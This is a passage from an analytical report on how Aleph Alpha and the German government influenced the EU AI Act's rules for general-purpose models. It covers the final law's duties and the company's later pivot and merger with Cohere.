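The economy ministry was worried about American models before the 12 meetings began. BMWK's *KI-Roundtable zu großen KI-Modellen* (2023), a briefing dated 18 April, warned that Germany might fall behind on foundation models and become dependent on American ones, in which case German companies would have to hand over sensitive data and find it hard to switch providers. The officials compared private AI investment in 2022, $47 billion in the United States and $2 billion in Germany, and cited Aleph Alpha's €28 million as an example of how little Europe had to offer. They also listed its Luminous model among Germany's "relatively successful" ones.

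This shows that the ministry had its own motive, but not that it had already decided to oppose rules for models. The briefing was about persuading company boards to invest and hardly touched on the AI Act. In it, officials also advised against bringing up state funding at the meeting because they doubted the budget had room for it. A government that cannot offer subsidies has some reason to offer lighter rules instead, although the officials did not make that connection.

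The ministry's view was not independent of industry either. The briefing relied on a feasibility study that the German AI Association had presented with the ministry's financial support, and the association was to give the opening talk at the round table. The study's figures for the American and Chinese shares of large models also appear in the committee's question to Andrulis in May and in Reinhard Brandl's speech in November. Politicians, officials and companies took the same numbers from the same source, so similar language is weak evidence of who persuaded whom.

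Much larger companies lobbied in the same direction. After Parliament's vote in June 2023, more than 150 people, most of them business leaders, signed an *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission*, the Council and Parliament. They objected that the Act would regulate foundation models heavily "regardless of their use cases". The signatories included the heads of Siemens and Deutsche Telekom, the chairman of Airbus, both leaders of the German AI Association and Mistral's three technical founders, but not Andrulis. Hacker also signed, although he later criticised the governments' plan for self-regulation. His positions are fairly consistent, because the letter asked more of developers than the non-paper did. It called for safety testing and a duty of care that "must be enforced", with an expert regulator to work out the details.

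In mid-November the German and French industry federations, BDI and MEDEF, wrote to the negotiators to oppose the two-tier regulation of foundation models, Table.Media reported on the 17th. The non-paper, which flatly rejected two tiers, followed a day later. On that point it is closer to the federations' letter than to anything in Andrulis's May statement. On 23 November Bitkom, the digital industry's association, backed the three governments in *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), calling the tiered approach "a wrong track" because a model's size does not measure its risk. That came too late to have caused the governments' position, but it shows that the position had support well beyond one start-up.

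The German AI Association's members included both developers of foundation models and the far more numerous companies that used those models. In its statement of 30 November, it took the developers' side on copyright, which it thought existing law already covered, and on the risk of having to disclose trade secrets. But it wanted minimum requirements for developers, for the sake of its other members. The government had therefore chosen a position closer to the interests of the few German companies that built foundation models than to those of the AI sector as a whole, which is one of the better points in the critics' favour.

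Party politics explains part of the choice. The FDP was generally sceptical of new rules for business, and Wissing would probably have opposed Article 28b even if Aleph Alpha had never asked him to. Party politics does not explain Habeck's position, since his fellow Greens in the European Parliament wanted binding duties for developers. He was more likely influenced by concern about technological dependence and the appeal of a German champion.

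### Mistral and Cédric O

France had its own AI champion, Mistral, and by most accounts pressed at least as hard as Germany. Mistral was founded in April 2023 and had 22 employees, yet within about two months its representatives had met Roberto Viola, who runs the Commission's digital department. President Emmanuel Macron also invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen Macron make an announcement based on it the next. Nobody has given such a direct account of Aleph Alpha's influence, though it is unclear from Polu's remark whether the announcement concerned the AI Act.

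Mistral's best-known lobbyist was Cédric O, France's secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022. He became a co-founder and advised the company on public affairs until February 2024. France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government. Corporate Europe Observatory accuses him of changing sides, because as a minister he had said "we need more regulation" of AI.

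O denied this under oath before a French parliamentary inquiry on 13 May 2026. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), he said that his positions had not changed "one iota". He described the original version of the Act as very balanced and objected only to the later decision to regulate the technology itself. This is coherent, since the draft he knew as a minister dealt with uses of AI. His dates are less convincing, because he told the inquiry that the provisions he objected to had entered the negotiations in September 2023, but he had signed the open letter against Parliament's rules for foundation models in June.

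French pressure may help explain why Germany's doubts became a joint demand weeks before the deadline, since neither country could block the law alone. It explains the doubts themselves less convincingly, because German politicians had voiced them at home. The national champions also don't explain why Italy signed, because Corporate Europe Observatory named no Italian company with similar access.

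### Access, wording and timing

The 12 meetings gave Aleph Alpha ample opportunity to persuade ministers. To judge how unusual that was, we would need to know how often the same ministers met critics of the industry or companies that used foundation models. The campaigners gave a comparable figure only for Brussels, where 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with business. Andrulis objected to Article 28b in May, and the government's opposition became visible only in the autumn. That sequence is compatible with influence, but also with both having read the same draft and disliked it for similar reasons. The ministries' internal drafts on Article 28b from June to October, compared with the dates and agendas of the meetings, would be much better evidence of whether the company swayed the government.

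On the present evidence, Aleph Alpha's lobbying probably made ministers more confident in a position several of them already leaned toward. The company's existence may have mattered more than its lobbying. Without a German developer, strict duties on foundation models would have fallen almost entirely on foreign companies, while German businesses building on those models would have benefited from better documentation. Wissing and the industry federations might still have objected, but Habeck would have had much less reason to join them.

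## What did the final law require, and what became of Aleph Alpha?

The negotiators met on 6 December 2023 and reached a provisional agreement on 8 December. Tabea Rößner, who chaired the Bundestag's digital committee, said the session lasted 38 hours. The agreement largely followed the Commission's November compromise. The law would use the term "general-purpose AI models" (GPAI models) instead of foundation models. Its rules would bind all developers of these models, with additional requirements for those whose models carried "systemic risk", the Act's label for large-scale risks from the most capable models. The negotiators did not adopt the proposal by Germany, France and Italy to leave models to a code of conduct.

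### Seven weeks of German hesitation

The German government did not immediately say whether it would vote for the deal. On 13 December, when Berlin still had only fragments of the text, Volker Wissing told the digital committee that he did not want Europe to become the most strictly regulated market and would look closely at the written result, according to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023). In mid-January, France and Germany said they wanted to revisit the rules for general-purpose AI because they feared for their national champions, Mangin reported in *Artificial intelligence*. The FDP was also pressing for lighter requirements.

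Wissing gave way on 30 January 2024, three days before the vote. He called the result "an acceptable compromise" and said he had won improvements for small and medium-sized companies. According to IAPP, the concession his spokesman described was about medical devices, not foundation models. The ministry had asked the Commission to clarify that the Act did not apply to the use of AI in medical devices. The exemption cannot have been broad, because the Act still lists EU medical-device law among the product laws that can make an AI system high-risk.

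On 2 February the member states' ambassadors approved the text unanimously. France still wanted an assurance that the Act would not overburden its AI companies, but it had lost its leverage. Germany, France, Italy and Austria reportedly had reservations in January, but without Germany the other three have only about 30% of the EU's population, too little to block the law. Parliament adopted the Act in March, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

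### What the Act asks of model developers

Article 53 applies to every provider of a GPAI model. The provider has to:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how it trained and tested it and the results of its evaluations, and hand this to the authorities on request;
- give downstream companies the information they need to understand the model's abilities and limits and to meet their own duties;
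- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rights holders who have opted out of text and data mining;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training.

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

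Article 55 adds four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the models, including through red-teaming; assess and reduce the systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models and the hardware they run on against attack. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations, though a developer can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the group, using criteria such as the number of registered users, and can adjust the threshold as the technology changes.

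Article 56 provides for codes of practice, which spell out how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still comply and show the Commission that it does so by other adequate means.

| | Who is bound | Duties | Checks | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 28b (June 2023) | every developer | reduce foreseeable risks, vet data, test, document, register | documentation kept for authorities for ten years | fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |
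| Tiered approach (October 2023) | every developer, with more for very capable models and widely used systems | documentation, standard evaluations and internal red-teaming; outside red-teaming higher up | testers vetted by the EU, a new office in the Commission | no agreed wording |
| Non-paper (November 2023) | every developer, through a code of conduct | a model card for each model | a body that "could check" the cards | none at first |
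| Final Act (2024) | every developer, with more for systemic risk | documentation, copyright policy, training summary; for systemic risk also testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | the Commission's AI Office, which can demand documents and evaluate models | fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The maximum fine in the final law is higher than in Parliament's text. The "whichever is higher" rule means that even a start-up with hardly any sales could in theory be fined €15 million, although the Act requires fines to be proportionate.

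### What Germany won and lost

Franziska Brantner, a Green state secretary in Robert Habeck's ministry, told the committee on 13 December that the outcome on foundation models was "very close" to what Germany had proposed. She said the government had only wanted smaller developers to implement the rules through codes of practice, and had never wanted to keep models out of the regulation altogether.

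This is hard to reconcile with the non-paper, which called for the Act to regulate AI systems instead of models, proposed a code for all foundation models regardless of the developer's size, and rejected two tiers. Klaus Meyer-Cabri of the justice ministry gave a more accurate account in the same meeting. He recalled that the government had asked for "mandatory self-regulation" of models, and claimed only that its initiative had left models less regulated than Parliament originally intended.

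The non-paper proposed a code in place of legal duties. Germany did get codes into the Act, but under Article 56 a code is one way of proving compliance with duties that apply anyway and that the Commission can enforce with fines.

The government's more substantial gain was that most developers no longer had to reduce a model's risks before releasing it, as Article 28b would have required. It is less clear how much of this the government owed to the non-paper. Brantner measured the paper's effect against the original positions of Parliament and the Council, but Parliament had already moved towards the tiered approach in October. The final Act is slightly softer than the October plan in two respects. Ordinary developers must document their tests but need not run a standard set, and developers in the strict tier need not give access to outside testers vetted by the EU. The Act is tougher in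 another respect, because its threshold for the strict tier is a tenth of the one the Spanish presidency first considered.

Brantner also praised the transparency duties for helping small companies that build high-risk applications, much as the Mozilla Foundation and the German AI Association had argued. But she said the government was critical of the planned exemption for open-source models.

Thomas Jarzombek of the opposition Christian Democrats called the deal the "worst of both worlds", partly because he thought it buried foundation models in bureaucracy. His colleague Reinhard Brandl thought most of the non-paper had been left out of the deal. Brandl was right about the principle, since models are now subject to binding law. But Brantner had a point about the burden on a company like Aleph Alpha, which is far lighter than it would have been under Article 28b.

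### Whom the strict tier catches

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Two of these run the text through the model, and the other four calculate how to adjust the parameters. A fair estimate for training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens is therefore 6 × *N* × *D* operations.

For a Luminous model with 70 billion parameters, that is 420 billion operations per token. Aleph Alpha would have had to train it on about 24 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10^25 operations. Meta trained its Llama 2 model of the same size, released in 2023, on 2 trillion tokens, which is about 8% of the threshold.

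Kolibri, the model that Aleph Alpha released in October 2026, is even further below the threshold. It has 78.1 billion parameters, but the estimate counts only the 3.46 billion it uses for any one token. At that size, it would need about 480 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. Aleph Alpha used 20 trillion in pre-training and about 3.4 trillion more afterwards, according to Le Fil IA's *Aleph Alpha lance Kolibri, un modèle MoE anglais-allemand en poids ouverts* (2026). Training therefore took roughly 4.9 × 10^23 operations, or 5% of the threshold. The estimate omits some computation, especially on long texts, but not nearly enough to make up the twentyfold difference.

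So the strict tier would almost certainly not have applied to Aleph Alpha in 2023, and it still would not today unless the Commission designated one of the company's models individually. The government had reason to know this. When the committee asked which models the strict tier would cover, Brantner answered that, from what the ministry had heard, it would cover GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. The direct cost of complying with the strict duties therefore cannot explain why Germany opposed two tiers on behalf of small European providers. Possible explanations are the fear that customers would have less trust in less regulated providers and the hope that Aleph Alpha would one day train models large enough to fall under the strict tier.

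### "Not horrible"

Aleph Alpha welcomed the December deal "moderately". It thought recent changes would probably prevent overregulation in certain areas, but complained that the text still left many legal terms undefined and that the uncertainty might hurt smaller providers. Jonas Andrulis had raised the same objection in May. He later called the Act "not horrible" and said earlier drafts had been "much worse", but warned about compliance costs, according to MLex's *EU's AI Act is 'not horrible,' Aleph Alpha CEO says*.

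By the time the Act's duties for models began to apply in August 2025, Aleph Alpha had turned from training foundation models to business software. Europe Alternatives' company profile, *Aleph Alpha*, dates the change to 5 September 2024. The new product, PhariaAI, gave companies and governments tools for building and running AI applications, and combined Aleph Alpha's own technology with open-source models. The company still released its own small models, with 7 billion parameters, but it retired Luminous.

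Aleph Alpha now used the law as a selling point. An August 2024 headline in Techzine read that its open-source models "fully comply with the AI Act", a year before the Act's requirements applied to them. The European Open Source AI Index, however, described Luminous as "certainly not" transparent and ranked its successor, Pharia, somewhere in the middle.

On 28 July 2025 the company told the AI Office that it intended to sign only the transparency and copyright chapters of the code of practice for GPAI models, as Bertuzzi reported in *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* (2025). It had little reason to sign the third chapter, on systemic risk, because that chapter concerns only developers in the strict tier and Aleph Alpha was far from that tier.

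In its blog post *A Signature and a Stance*, Aleph Alpha confirmed that it had signed the code, which it said it had helped shape at the AI Office's invitation. It praised the code for scaling obligations to a provider's size and for basing enforcement on dialogue. It wrote that progress "does not come from resisting rules, but from engaging with them", a considerable change of tone from its lobby papers, which had asked for no rules on models at all. But the expensive duties had gone, and those it was now accepting were fairly close to the openness towards business customers that Andrulis had supported in May 2023.

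### From national champion to merger partner

Andrulis stepped down as chief executive in October 2025 and kept a 28% stake, according to a January 2026 Heise report cited in Simplify's *Applied Researcher*. Reto Spörri and Ilhan Scheer took over. Xpert.Digital reports that Andrulis left the company in mid-January 2026. The Schwarz Group agreed to buy Bosch's shares, which would raise its stake from nearly 14% to about 20%.

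On 24 April 2026, Aleph Alpha and Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models for businesses, announced that they planned to combine. The Schwarz Group's companies also said in the announcement, Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026), that they would put €500 million of structured financing into Cohere's next funding round. That is more than the whole funding package Aleph Alpha presented beside Habeck in 2023.

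The two companies signed a merger agreement on 16 September, still subject to regulatory approval (Potter, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*). The deal is reportedly worth $20 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). It does not appear to have closed by early December. The combined company will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin (Soltys, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*). Both companies present the merger as a gain for "sovereign" AI, meaning AI that customers can control themselves. This is a looser idea of sovereignty than Habeck's in 2023, which depended on Europe having its own AI companies.

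On 3 October, less than three weeks after signing, Aleph Alpha released Kolibri. According to Kumar's *Aleph Alpha Kolibri* (2026), the company trained the model from scratch in Germany and Finland and designed it with the AI Act in mind "from the ground up". It works in German and English, and anyone can download it under an open-source licence. dpa-AFX's *Aleph Alpha* (2026) reports that the company aims it at public administration and industry. LeMagIT's *Kolibri* (2026) judged that it was not the strongest open model of its kind, but counted its German, its compliance with European law and its efficiency in its favour. Aleph Alpha had thus returned to training a general-purpose model two years after giving up the race to build them, though at a modest scale and for a narrower market.

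### Did regulation hold the company back?

German founders have often blamed the Act for slowing their industry. Sifted's *German startups rally behind new government's bid to water down AI Act* (2025) quotes Daniel Khachab, who founded the food-ordering software company Choco, as saying that the Act "is stalling the very innovation it aims to regulate". In Aleph Alpha's case, the evidence suggests that other factors were responsible.

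Andrulis gave a commercial reason for the company's change of course in 2024. He said that having a European language model was no longer enough of a business: "It doesn't justify the investment." The timing fits his account, because the company changed course eleven months before the duties for GPAI models began to apply, and models already on the market by then had until August 2027 to comply. Its 2023 sales were far below forecast, which is a simpler explanation than the law. Mistral faced the same law and kept training large models.

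The expectation of rules may still have done some harm. Andrulis told the Bundestag in 2023 that customers were already raising the rules in contract negotiations, but nobody has measured how many deals fell through as a result. The direct costs look small. A study by the German AI Association and the investment firm General Catalyst, cited by Sifted, estimated that compliance could cost a start-up €200,000 a year, about 0.2% of the equity that Aleph Alpha raised in 2023.

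### The rules in late 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce the duties for GPAI models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order its developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market, and impose fines. Kolibri has no grace period because it came out after August 2025. Aleph Alpha is probably exempt from most of the documentation duties because Kolibri has an open-source licence. The German government had viewed this exemption critically. The company still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

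In March 2025, during the coalition talks that led to Germany's new government, the Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats discussed revising the Act to make it more "innovation-friendly", according to a leaked memo that Sifted describes. Andrulis saw "plenty of small things" to improve, but worried that reopening the law would take time and create new uncertainty at a time when companies needed to expand their AI business.

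In November 2025 the Commission proposed its own revision of the Act, the Digital Omnibus, which would mainly postpone the requirements for high-risk uses of AI. Germany, France and Italy had supported those requirements in 2023 but opposed the core duties for model developers, which the proposal would leave in place.
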